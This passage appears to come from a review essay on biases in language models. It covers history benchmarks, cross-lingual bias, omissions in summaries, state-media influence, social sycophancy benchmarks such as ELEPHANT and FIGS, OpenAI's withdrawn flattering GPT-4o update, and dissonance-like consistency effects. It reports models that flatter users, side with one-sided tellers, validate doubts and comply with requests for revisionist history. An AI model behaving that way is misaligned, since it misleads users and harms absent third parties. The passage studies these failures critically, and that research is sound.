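Results also varied by type of request. Social media posts and museum labels did badly, while textbook chapters and fact-checks did well. Lack of space may explain some omissions in a 280-character post, but it can't explain them all, because commemorative speeches also did badly and, at 350 to 400 words, were about as long as the newspaper articles. People giving memorial speeches often avoid assigning blame, and models may have learned that habit along with the genre. The debate requests are harder to interpret because they asked for one paragraph on each side, while the judges' instructions penalised answers that didn't conclude in favour of the factual side.

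The results varied considerably by judge, with one rejecting 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers and another rejecting 28%. In a check of 30 answers, the judges' majority verdict matched that of five human raters 86% of the time, which is decent agreement on a small sample. No professional historians helped write the reference summaries, and seven countries supply 84% of the events.

Ortu and colleagues also tested prompts that openly requested the revisionist account, for example by asking for a patriotic perspective or a defence of the country against false accusations. The rejection rate rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. This rate measures compliance, since a model with no slant of its own that always followed instructions would score 100%. The model that wrote these prompts had also seen the revisionist summary, so a prompt could contain many of the claims that the answer then repeated. The result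 raises a serious concern about propaganda, but it provides very little evidence about which version of history a model gives when nobody asks for a particular one.

### Romanian history in four languages

Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) tested whether a model's view of a disputed event changes with the language of the prompt, which HistoricalMisinfo doesn't test. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, they gave 13 models 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The models had to answer yes or no, then rate their agreement from 1 to 10, then write a short essay.

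One statement was that Transylvania had a mostly Romanian population in 1918. Romania and Hungary have long disputed the region, and the answers in Hungarian differed sharply from the rest. Their agreement with the consensus across all models and languages was 0.38, where 1 is complete agreement. But answers in all four languages agreed almost completely that the Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. This is roughly what one would expect if models had learned separate national memories on some subjects and a shared account on others.

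Other results fit that explanation less well. The largest departure was in Russian, with an agreement of 0.15 on whether the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable". Russian writing may well portray him more favorably, but a slightly different translation of such a strong word could also change the answer from yes to no.

Depending on the language, only 75% to 81% of the models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same across four identical runs. With that much noise and only 14 statements, any single difference between two languages is weak evidence. Models also sometimes reversed their position when asked to answer on the 10-point scale instead of yes or no. Cocu and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to training data, but they didn't examine any.

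### What models leave out when they retell a story

A model that answers a history question from memory may omit something because it never learned it. When a model summarises a text, all the facts are in its input, so a lack of knowledge can't explain what it leaves out.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran the first well-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. Psychologists have long studied memory with a laboratory version of the telephone game, in which one person reads a story and retells it to the next. Acerbi and Stubbersfield took stories from five such studies and had the January 2023 version of ChatGPT summarise each one, then summarise its own summary, and so on for three steps. They told it to make the story shorter and allowed it to omit information.

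In one story, a wife cooks for her husband's boss and also goes out for drinks with friends. ChatGPT's summaries kept more of the details that fit the gender stereotype, as people's retellings had. Like people, ChatGPT also kept more negative events than positive ones, and more about relationships than about missed lectures or the weather. When a character saw a man taking an old woman's bag, the retellings mostly described him as a thief rather than a helper. Most of the change happened in the first summary.

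Acerbi and Stubbersfield inferred that such content must be widespread in the training data. They didn't test this, and some of the results have simpler explanations. In one experiment, the text was a report on running shoes for a friend who wanted to buy a pair. ChatGPT kept the warning about sprained ankles and dropped more of the rest, as any sensible adviser would. ChatGPT may also have reached a similar stereotyped version to people's through a different process. It favoured the stereotype from the first step, whereas people in the human study at first kept more of the details that broke the stereotype and showed the opposite pattern only further along the chain.

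Newer work has found different results. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash, asking the model at each step to pass on the important parts of a message. One message was an invented news story about a city planning to renovate its libraries. On average, 8.8 of 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, and the cost of $4.7 million usually did. Quotations, percentages and hedges mostly disappeared within a few steps, so a councilman's warning that the budget was likely to increase was lost much more easily than the budget figure.

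Other chains started from ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. All ten drifted towards the same moderate level of confidence. When chains started from a text that set out three views on data privacy, the final texts kept fewer than one of those views on average, and only 59% still acknowledged that the issue involved trade-offs. Emotion also faded, especially morally charged negative emotion.

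That last finding is almost the reverse of what Acerbi and Stubbersfield saw, and it shows that a model trained largely on human text doesn't always retell stories as people usually do. The two studies used different models, stories, prompts and chain lengths, so we can't tell which difference matters. One plausible explanation is that later training gives assistants a calm, analytical tone that overrides habits from pretraining.

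Selective remembering also requires that the omissions suit someone. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) offers some evidence that they often don't. Three of its four models changed the framing of 14.5% to 16% of the texts they summarised, and the fourth, a small model called Phi-3-mini, changed 34.5%. In news interviews, though, shifts from neutral to negative were nearly as common as shifts from negative to neutral, which looks more like noise than a slant.

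Models' omissions show a clearer direction when they summarise personal stories. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, had three small open models summarise sections of 154 interviews in which Americans described the main chapters of their lives. Psychology researchers who knew the material read eight interviews in full and compared them with the summaries. They repeatedly found that the models omitted or glossed over painful events. One set of summaries consistently left out a brother's death, and another mentioned a father's murder only in passing and matter-of-factly. The themes the models listed most often were resilience, family and personal growth.

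Learning from uplifting memoirs is only one possible explanation for this. Subbiah and colleagues' prompt asked how each person found meaning in life and what their core values were, which invites an uplifting answer. The participants may also have talked a lot about resilience and growth. When a summary omitted a woman's account of childhood abuse, the researchers suggested that safety training might be responsible, in which case the omission would not be inherited from the web. Not every mistake was flattering. One man described early success at school followed by addiction, and a summary reduced his whole life to the addiction.

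Finding such omissions takes a lot of careful reading, because a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose an automatic method that edits the source instead. Suppose a model has summarised the full story of Marta and Owen's electricity bill. The method changes one fact in the story, so that Marta's money arrives on Tuesday rather than Saturday, and leaves the summary as it is. It then measures how much the summary's probability drops:

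$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x')\big],$$

where $x$ is the original story, $x'$ is the edited one, and $y$ is the summary, which has $n$ tokens. If the summary mentions Marta's late payment, the edit should make it less probable. If $\Delta$ stays near zero, the summary probably left the payment out. Karkehabadi and colleagues combine several edits of the same fact to reduce the influence of any one replacement. Their method separated covered facts from omitted ones with a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for the best method that only looked at the text. It still reacts to wording as well as content, so it can flag likely omissions but can't replace a reader.

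### Institutional narratives

These studies all look at facts missing from a model's answer. Hoffman, in *Ideologies Embed Taboos Against Common Knowledge Formation*, suggests that models can also lose conclusions they have just reached. The essay reports informal conversations with Claude, Grok and ChatGPT.

In one, Hoffman asked Claude about missile strikes that Iran had launched that day in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. Claude's analysis indicated that Iran was aiming at military targets and that inaccuracy and falling debris explained the damage to civilians. When the next step of the argument depended on that conclusion, Claude produced an unsupported claim and filler. For about ten turns, Grok both affirmed and denied that the targets were exclusively military. In a separate conversation, ChatGPT worked through official American data on how long poultry must be held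 at a given temperature to kill bacteria. It accepted step by step that temperatures below the standard 165°F could be safe, but kept drifting back towards the standard figure.

Hoffman hypothesizes that models learn a kind of institutional narrative from human text, one that presents a policy choice as a fact about the world and has a single rule-breaking culprit while everyone else merely follows the rules. Under this hypothesis, a model can reason its way to a conclusion that spreads responsibility more evenly, but it can't keep that conclusion as a premise for later reasoning. Hoffman's essay also suggests that human motivated reasoning may often be a similar failure to carry a thought forward rather than a deliberate defence of a belief.

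The idea is interesting, but the evidence is thin, coming from only a handful of conversations on two topics. Hoffman pressed the models until they committed to an answer, and leading questions can produce agreement that disappears once the pressure stops. According to a footnote, Hoffman initially believed that Iran was deliberately hitting civilian targets, so any early hints probably pointed away from the conclusion the models reached. This helps address concerns about the opening questions, but not about the later pressure.

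Claude wrote the main diagnosis of the pattern, and fresh copies of Claude criticised the drafts. A model's explanation of its own behaviour needs independent support, and Hoffman says the chatbots are experimental subjects rather than authorities. ChatGPT was a clear counterexample, since it answered the Iran question straight away without any of the contradictions. Claude attributes this to "noise-reduction measures" at OpenAI but gives no evidence for them.

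Other explanations fit at least as well. A chatbot's caution about undercooked chicken might come from its developer's training rather than from institutional narratives on the web. The strikes on Iran had happened that day, so no training text could have described them, and conflicting news reports might make any model hesitate. A test would need many fresh conversations, with equally long chains of reasoning that lead either towards or away from an official position. Someone who didn't know which direction each chain led would then check whether the model still relied on its conclusion one turn later. If models dropped both kinds of conclusion equally often, the problem would be general inconsistency rather than a taboo.

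### One dominant memory or many national ones?

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, a 2025 study, supports the idea that models repeat a dominant memory of the past. It paired national viewpoints from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China on 109 historical events, and found that four popular models leaned towards the American one. The events came from Wikipedia, which may have tilted the test. Models show a similar imbalance when asked about inventions. They mentioned Marconi, Bell and the Wright brothers in nearly every answer about those men's inventions, whatever the language.

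There is also good evidence that models repeat national memories about subjects other than inventors. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that models answered more positively about China's institutions and leaders when prompted in Chinese than when given the same prompt in English. Models were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues call this comparison between countries correlational, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways.

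Models could plausibly pick up selective versions of the past from state media in their training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies articles from state media in 136 countries within pretraining corpora. It also cites an experiment in which further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. That experiment comes much closer to demonstrating inheritance than any comparison of finished models.

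The two kinds of memory are not equally strong, and in open answers the national one mostly seems to add to the dominant one. Fewer than 1% of answers about radio gave a single inventor as settled fact, and Marconi appeared in 98% of answers in languages other than Italian. So when answers to Russian questions mentioned Popov, they usually mentioned Marconi too. People overrate their own country's part in a war, and their national memories often give rivals less credit than these answers did. A yes-or-no answer can't include a second account, which may be partly why the Romanian study found such abrupt reversals between languages.

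Adding a national memory helps only people who ask in the right language, and only if the models have learned that memory. Someone who asks about radio in English is less likely to hear of Popov than someone who asks in Russian. Asking about insulin in Romanian didn't make models more likely to mention Paulescu, as about three in ten answers in that language also left him out.

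## Do models take the side of whoever tells the story?

A model answers questions about Popov from what it learned in training, but Marta's quarrel with Owen isn't in any training data. When she asks a chatbot whether she was in the wrong, it has to rely almost entirely on her account, which leaves out her late payment and uses the word "fine". Her account can slant the answer even if the model learned no slant in training.

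Marta's account is harder for a model to correct than a false fact, because nearly everything she says is true. If a user thinks that Nice is the capital of France, the model can check the claim against its training data and correct it. Models often fail even at this. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) found that six models shifted their yes-or-no answers towards whatever the user claimed to believe, including on physics and mathematics. With Marta, the most a model can do is recognize that it has only her side and ask about the other.

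A model can also please users by disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong". Telling them they did the right thing contradicts them, but it may be what they hoped to hear.

### Am I the Asshole?

The most detailed test of social sycophancy is *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark from the same research group (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It is based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that people want to keep up in front of others. A reply can protect a user's face by affirming it or by not challenging it.

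The benchmark has four sets of prompts. The first contains 3,027 open-ended advice questions that people had also answered. The second contains 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was at fault, and in every case the vote went against the poster. The third contains 3,777 statements that rest on an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The fourth contains 1,591 conflicts, each told from both sides.

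GPT-4o acts as the judge and marks each reply for three behaviours. Validation means reassuring users that their feelings or views are justified. Indirectness means hedging or making vague suggestions where clear guidance is possible. Framing means accepting the user's description of the situation without questioning it. The judge matched the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. A model's score on each behaviour is its average difference from people:

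$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i - h_i),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the model's reply to prompt $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and $h_i$ is the same for the human reply. A score of zero means that the model does it as often as people do.

Cheng and colleagues ran 11 models between March and September 2025. These are the averages:

| Behaviour | Models, advice questions | People, advice questions | Models minus people, posts where Reddit blamed the poster |
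|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% | 57 points |
| Framing | 88% | 60% | 34 points |

Models also left the user's assumption unchallenged in 86% of replies to assumption-laden statements. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception on the Reddit posts, validating posters about as often as people did and accepting their framing less often. Cheng and colleagues found Gemini less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but they note that an earlier test of factual agreement ranked it as more sycophantic. This suggests that a model that agrees more with false claims isn't always more likely to side with users in quarrels.

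People also accepted the user's framing in 60% of their answers, so the habit isn't unique to models. For the Reddit posts, the human baseline is top-voted comments from a forum where bluntness is normal. Part of the gap in validation may come from the difference between a forum comment and a private conversation.

These results also count against one simple version of inheritance, in which models reproduce the kind of comment that people leave under such posts. Those comments usually blame the poster, but Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that models cleared the poster in 51% of these cases. The leniency therefore isn't an imitation of this forum, though it could still come from gentler writing elsewhere in the corpus or from later training.

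### The same quarrel from the other side

A model that clears someone whom Reddit blamed may simply have different values from Reddit. Cheng and colleagues therefore took posts where the voters had sided with the poster and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's point of view. The model under test sees the two versions separately, and must answer each with only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). Its moral sycophancy score is

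$$S_{\text{moral}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i b_i,$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the model clears the teller of the original story, and $b_i$ is 1 if it clears the teller of the retold one. A model with stable values of almost any kind should rarely clear both.

On average, models cleared both tellers in 48% of pairs, but the rate varied widely. It was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, and 68% for the small Llama-3-8B. Flipping a coin for every answer would give 25%, so the three best models show little sign of generally siding with the teller, while most of the others do show signs of it.

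In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) quote a 15-year-old's question about getting angry with their mother, who went out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In GPT-4o's retelling from the mother's side, she asks about going out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". GPT-4o had to change the narrator, but it also gave the mother an excuse. So a model can write a self-justifying account for either party on request, as one would expect if it had learned both from next-token prediction.

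This makes the test harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues reason that people would endorse only one side of such a conflict, whatever their norms. That seems right for people who have heard both sides, but someone who has heard only one may reasonably find the teller not at fault based on that account.

In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Alexis Wang checked the retellings for changes and found that 52% had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Wang also found a rate of 49% for DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, and 66% for DeepSeek V3, which does not. Reasoning may help a model take the absent party into account, but two models are too few to establish this.

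The two permitted answers cause another problem, because they rule out the best reply to a one-sided story, which is that it's one-sided.

### Sympathy or taking sides?

Suppose a friend tells Marta that two days of silence must have been miserable, but that she shouldn't have shamed Owen in front of his friends. ELEPHANT's validation score would count the sympathy as sycophantic. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object in *FIGS* that such scores penalise warmth and could push developers towards cold, dismissive models.

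They tested the objection on 50 of ELEPHANT's own prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote two replies to each, with the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning. One reply ended with the conclusion the evidence supported, and the other ended by agreeing with the user. The validation judge flagged all of the sound replies and 96% of the flattering ones, so it did not distinguish between them. The framing judge did much better, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones. But when Luna wrote sound replies in five different styles, the framing judge flagged between 70% and 96% of them, depending on the style.

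Pulipaka and colleagues then had Luna write 200 deliberately cold replies. ELEPHANT's judges flagged only 2.5% of them for validation, none for indirectness and 19% for framing, a nearly perfect result. One reply went to someone whose fiancée's father had died suddenly, and who then found a strongly affectionate email chain. It was mostly orders, including "Delete nothing, block nobody, investigate nothing", and clearly treated the user poorly. The FIGS judge, which scores sympathy separately from sycophancy, failed 56.5% of the cold replies for how they treated the user. That judge applies the FIGS team's own rules, so its verdicts aren't independent support for those rules.

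The criticism is convincing for validation, indirectness and framing, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that validation may comfort some people. It doesn't apply to the paired verdicts, which Pulipaka and colleagues left out of these experiments. A model that answers only "YTA" or "NTA" can't express sympathy, so warmth alone can't worsen its score. It scores badly only if it answers "NTA" to both the mother and the teenager.

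ELEPHANT also reports how often models validated both tellers (60% of pairs) or accepted both framings (76%). The warmth problem affects these figures too, since a model can comfort Marta and later comfort Owen without contradicting itself if both had a bad week. The 48% is therefore the better measure of side-taking, though it needs some allowance for unfaithful retellings.

Warmth and side-taking may still be causally related. Klem and Peters cite evidence that training models to be warmer also makes them more sycophantic. A developer who trains a chatbot to be warmer might therefore also make it more likely to take the user's side, which is a reason to measure both.

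### "I" and "they"

If models favour the teller because the teller is the user, moving the story into the third person should make them fairer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with seven older models of about 7 billion parameters. The researchers added a wrong opinion to each of a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When the prompt began with a plain "I believe the right answer is", models chose the suggested wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. Some of that is ordinary error, since small models get many such questions wrong even without a wrong opinion in the prompt.

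They then compared an expert user's own opinion ("I am a professor in computer science, and I believe...") with the same opinion attributed to another expert ("they believe"). All seven models agreed more often with the first-person version, by 13.6% on average. Claimed expertise hardly mattered, as agreement with beginners and with experts differed by at most 4.4% for any model. Wang and colleagues suggest that models treat "I" as a direct appeal from the user. That is plausible, but an opinion about a multiple-choice question is much simpler than a story about a quarrel.

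Yuan, Han and colleagues used situations closer to Marta's in *What Did They Mean?* (2026). They wrote 12 first-person and 12 third-person prompts about ambiguous behaviour, such as a supervisor who has turned cold for no stated reason, and gave each to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. They counted a reply as "narrative alignment" when it developed the teller's tentative interpretation into a more definite story. In one prompt, a woman had laughed all evening but left without mentioning another meeting. Gemini's reply described "a strong possibility" that she was interested.

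Models sided with the teller in 13 of 36 replies to first-person accounts and 7 of 36 replies to third-person ones. A difference of six replies could easily be chance, especially as one author did all the coding and the situations were comparable rather than identical. Replies to third-person accounts more often replaced the teller's reading with another confident one (6 of 36, against 3 of 36). Only 9 of all 72 replies left the situation as uncertain as it was. So using the third person may have made models less likely to side with the teller without making their replies more careful about what was uncertain.

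ELEPHANT also tested prompts rewritten in the third person, and the results support the distinction between sympathy and side-taking. On posts where Reddit blamed the poster, GPT-4o's excess validation fell from 76 points to 32. But its paired verdicts changed little. It cleared both parties in 40% of conflicts with the original prompts and 35% with the rewritten ones. That share went from 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B and from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B.

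A simple explanation is that changing "I" to "Marta" removes the person who needs comforting but leaves the story and its omissions unchanged. Asking for the other side seems to work better. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to generate two opposite perspectives, its excess acceptance of framing on the same Reddit posts fell from 34 points to 16. They point out, however, that not everyone who is upset wants two opposing opinions.

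Later studies have refined the comparison. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) compares verdicts on first- and third-person versions of the same Reddit post. Its instructions address the FIGS objection by not counting a sympathetic opening as a difference if both replies reach the same verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version in which the narrator adds a sentence of guilt, such as "I feel like I messed up here", without changing any events. If the verdict changes systematically, the narrator's framing is the likely reason. The researcher Dana Calacci says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that small changes of this kind can flip a model's advice.

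What a user implies may influence a model more than the grammar of the prompt does. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash on 2,400 prompts about romantic relationships, phrased as statements, conditionals, questions or commands. The grammatical form made no systematic difference to sycophancy, but presupposing that the user was right had a stronger effect. When the researchers followed up with "Are you sure?", the models became more accepting of the user's premises and moral position. The size of that increase is uncertain because the automatic scores for framing often disagreed with human scores.

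### Newer models, in the app and outside it

ELEPHANT and most similar studies test models through an API, the interface developers use to connect software to a model. Most people use a chat app instead, where the provider may add hidden instructions, memory or safety filters. Klem and Peters compared API and chat app responses for four models, using 1,000 posts where Reddit users blamed the poster and 1,000 pairs of retold conflicts. The table shows the share of responses that counted as sycophantic, pooled over ELEPHANT's four measures.

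| Model | API | Chat app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These totals mix the warmth-sensitive scores with the paired verdicts, and the verdicts are more interesting on their own. ChatGPT cleared both parties 24.2 percentage points more often in the app than through the API, although its validation rate was practically the same in both. So side-taking can rise without more reassurance. DeepSeek instead cleared both parties less often in the app (43.0% of pairs) than through the API (82.3%).

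Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's result may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, which consistent judgments could support. But a cultural difference between developers can't easily explain why DeepSeek's app and API gave different results. Hidden instructions or some other feature of the app seem more likely, though the study couldn't isolate one. If the app and the API do run the same model, the same training text is compatible with very different amounts of side-taking, so no single rate can measure what a model inherited.

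Sycophancy persists in still newer models, which FIGS tested in conversations where a simulated user keeps pressing for five messages. With an ordinary system prompt, sycophancy failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. These rates aren't comparable with ELEPHANT's, because FIGS covers many topics besides quarrels, and Pulipaka and colleagues favoured scenarios that another model had failed.

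The models are easy to steer with prompts, however. An instruction to put accuracy first cut sycophancy to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini, but it also raised Gemini's rate of failing to acknowledge users' feelings from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt with instructions to be both honest and proportionately warm avoided that side effect and reduced sycophancy to 8.2% for Astra and 24.9% for Gemini. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

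Tests with a single reply probably miss much of the sycophancy. In FIGS, 94% of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the model's first reply. Calacci also found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model, and regards rates from brief exchanges as "a bit of a floor".

### What agreeable advice does to a quarrel

Whether this matters to Owen depends on what Marta does next. Cheng and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which Reddit had blamed the narrator, then read an AI reply that sided with either the narrator or Reddit. They answered as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

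People who got the sycophantic version felt more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and 1 point in the real ones. Their willingness to repair the relationship by apologising, putting things right or changing their own behaviour was 28% lower in the imagined conflicts and 10% lower in the real ones. Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made little difference to these effects.

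The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason people were less willing to make amends, though they looked into it only afterwards. If they are right, the chatbot compounds Marta's omission of Owen's side by giving her no reason to think about it.

The 10% is the more realistic figure, but it measures people's intentions straight after a chat, not whether they apologised. Both experiments also compare an agreeable chatbot with a critical one and have no group that received no advice, so we can't tell whether the agreeable chatbot hardened people's views or the critical one softened them. Nobody had an independent record of the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

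People rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relies on user ratings could therefore make its chatbot worse at judging quarrels while those ratings rise.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began restoring the previous version three days later because the updated model was behaving badly. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

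OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Outsiders can't verify this explanation, because OpenAI hasn't published the training data or the rewards. But sycophancy jumped when later training changed, so the jump is poor evidence that the model had picked up the habit from human text.

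OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

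## Do models defend their own earlier choices?

If a user tells a chatbot they regret taking its advice to confront someone, a sycophantic model will probably drop that advice, while a model that had picked up people's habit of defending their choices would stand by it. Researchers have found both tendencies, sometimes in the same model.

### Essays about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* gave GPT-4o the essay-writing task from research on cognitive dissonance. In October 2024, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and, as a control, 50 about the normal distribution. It was then told that the next task was unrelated and asked for its "true perceptions" of Putin, based on broad knowledge rather than on the essay. It rated his leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. Compared with the control essays, favourable essays raised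 the average rating by about one standard deviation, and hostile essays lowered it by about as much.

This could easily be a context effect, since a page of praise for Putin makes further praise more probable, even after an instruction to ignore it. The researchers accept that possibility, so they ran a second experiment with 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. In half of the conversations, the prompt said that GPT-4o could "freely choose" which essay to write, but that the researchers already had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. In the other half, the prompt ordered it to write one essay or the other. The table shows the average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

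| Essay | Ordered | "Free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution (control) | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 when the prompt gave an order and about a third larger, 2.32, when it offered a choice. So most of the shift doesn't depend on choice. The choice wording also raised ratings slightly in the control condition, so the raw ratings understate its effect on the hostile essays. Measured against the matching control, offering a choice added just under 0.3 to the shift in each direction.

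One worry was that GPT-4o might write better essays when offered a choice, and so produce more persuasive text for itself to read. The researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on quality and on how positive they were. Adjusting for those ratings barely changed the result.

They also stress that the effects are far larger than those in experiments on people. That comparison is misleading, because the usual measure of effect size divides the difference between two averages by the spread within each group:

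$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}.$$

People disagree a lot about Putin, whereas repeated runs of one model give similar answers. The resulting small standard deviation $s$ can make the effect size $d$ very large even if the ratings move only modestly.

### Selfhood, wording or a textbook?

In the classic theories, choice matters because people relate a freely chosen act to their idea of themselves. *Kernels of Selfhood* therefore interprets the result as evidence of a "functional analog" of human selfhood in GPT-4o, though it describes this as mimicry and does not claim that the model is conscious or has free will. Steven Lehr, the study's first author, argues in the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) that positive text earlier in the conversation could explain some of the shift, but not why the shift was larger when GPT-4o was offered a choice.

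This argument rules out only a narrow kind of context effect, in which nothing but the tone of the essay carries over. The offer of a choice is also text earlier in the conversation, and it differs from the order in more than one way. For example, it includes the researchers' reason for wanting a particular essay, and it may lead GPT-4o to begin by announcing which side it has picked. Cummins and colleagues make a similar objection in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, pointing out that apparently irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's output without requiring anything like a self.

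In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they had claimed only mimicry, and they present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. Neither side thinks GPT-4o feels discomfort, and both accept that earlier text in the conversation can shift its ratings. They disagree about whether the word "choose" has an effect of its own.

A cleaner test would use the same finished essay in every conversation and vary only the request before it, with many versions of the order, the choice and an irrelevant remark of similar length. If irrelevant remarks also moved the ratings by 0.3, explaining the choice effect would not require assuming that the model has a self.

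GPT-4o may also be imitating published dissonance experiments. Its training text very probably includes many accounts of them, and the researchers deliberately used the standard wording. Lehr told the Gazette that cognitive dissonance "isn't known to be embedded in language" as group-based biases are. But even if ordinary writing contains no trace of it, psychology textbooks describe the expected result when people freely choose to write the essay.

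The feeling of choice made no difference in the 39-laboratory replication, which makes this explanation more plausible. GPT-4o behaved more like the participants described in textbooks than like those in the replication. The topics and procedures differed, so this isn't conclusive. But if GPT-4o learned the choice effect from textbooks, that wouldn't count as inheritance.

*Kernels of Selfhood* argues that because models learn mainly from human language, any trait they show must come at least partly from that language. This claim is too broad to help here, because it would be true whether a model learned from people excusing themselves or from psychologists writing about those excuses.

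The textbook explanation doesn't easily account for another result. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 2 to play the participants in three classic experiments. In one, a participant spends half an hour turning pegs on a board and then accepts a small payment to tell the next person that the task was enjoyable. With a character and memories but no added psychological theory, the model showed no attitude change in any of the experiments. The expected changes appeared only when the researchers added reasoning steps from a particular theory, such as looking for conflicts between the character's beliefs and behaviour and choosing a way to resolve them.

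The plain version's failure to reproduce the experiment counts against the idea that models simply replay famous experiments. GPT-4o's Putin result could still be sound, because Gemma 2 is a different model and was playing a character rather than answering as itself. The simulations also needed a lot of manual adjustment. For instance, when every character came to the laboratory from the same café, some showed unintended dissonance because a café didn't suit their personality. Effects this sensitive to the setting are hard to attribute to a general drive for consistency.

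### Seeing one's own answer

There is no correct rating of Putin, so it's hard to say how much GPT-4o should have moved. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used questions with right answers instead. Most of its tests were on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt offered advice and asked for a final answer.

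The model could still see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx". The researchers still knew what the model had answered and how confident it had been. They couldn't hide a person's first answer this way, because the person would remember it. The researchers controlled all the advice, which they attributed to a fictional second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

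Gemma switched answers in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice disagreed with its first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the advice was blank, it never switched from a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a 0-to-1 scale, although the answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also kept visible answers more than hidden ones.

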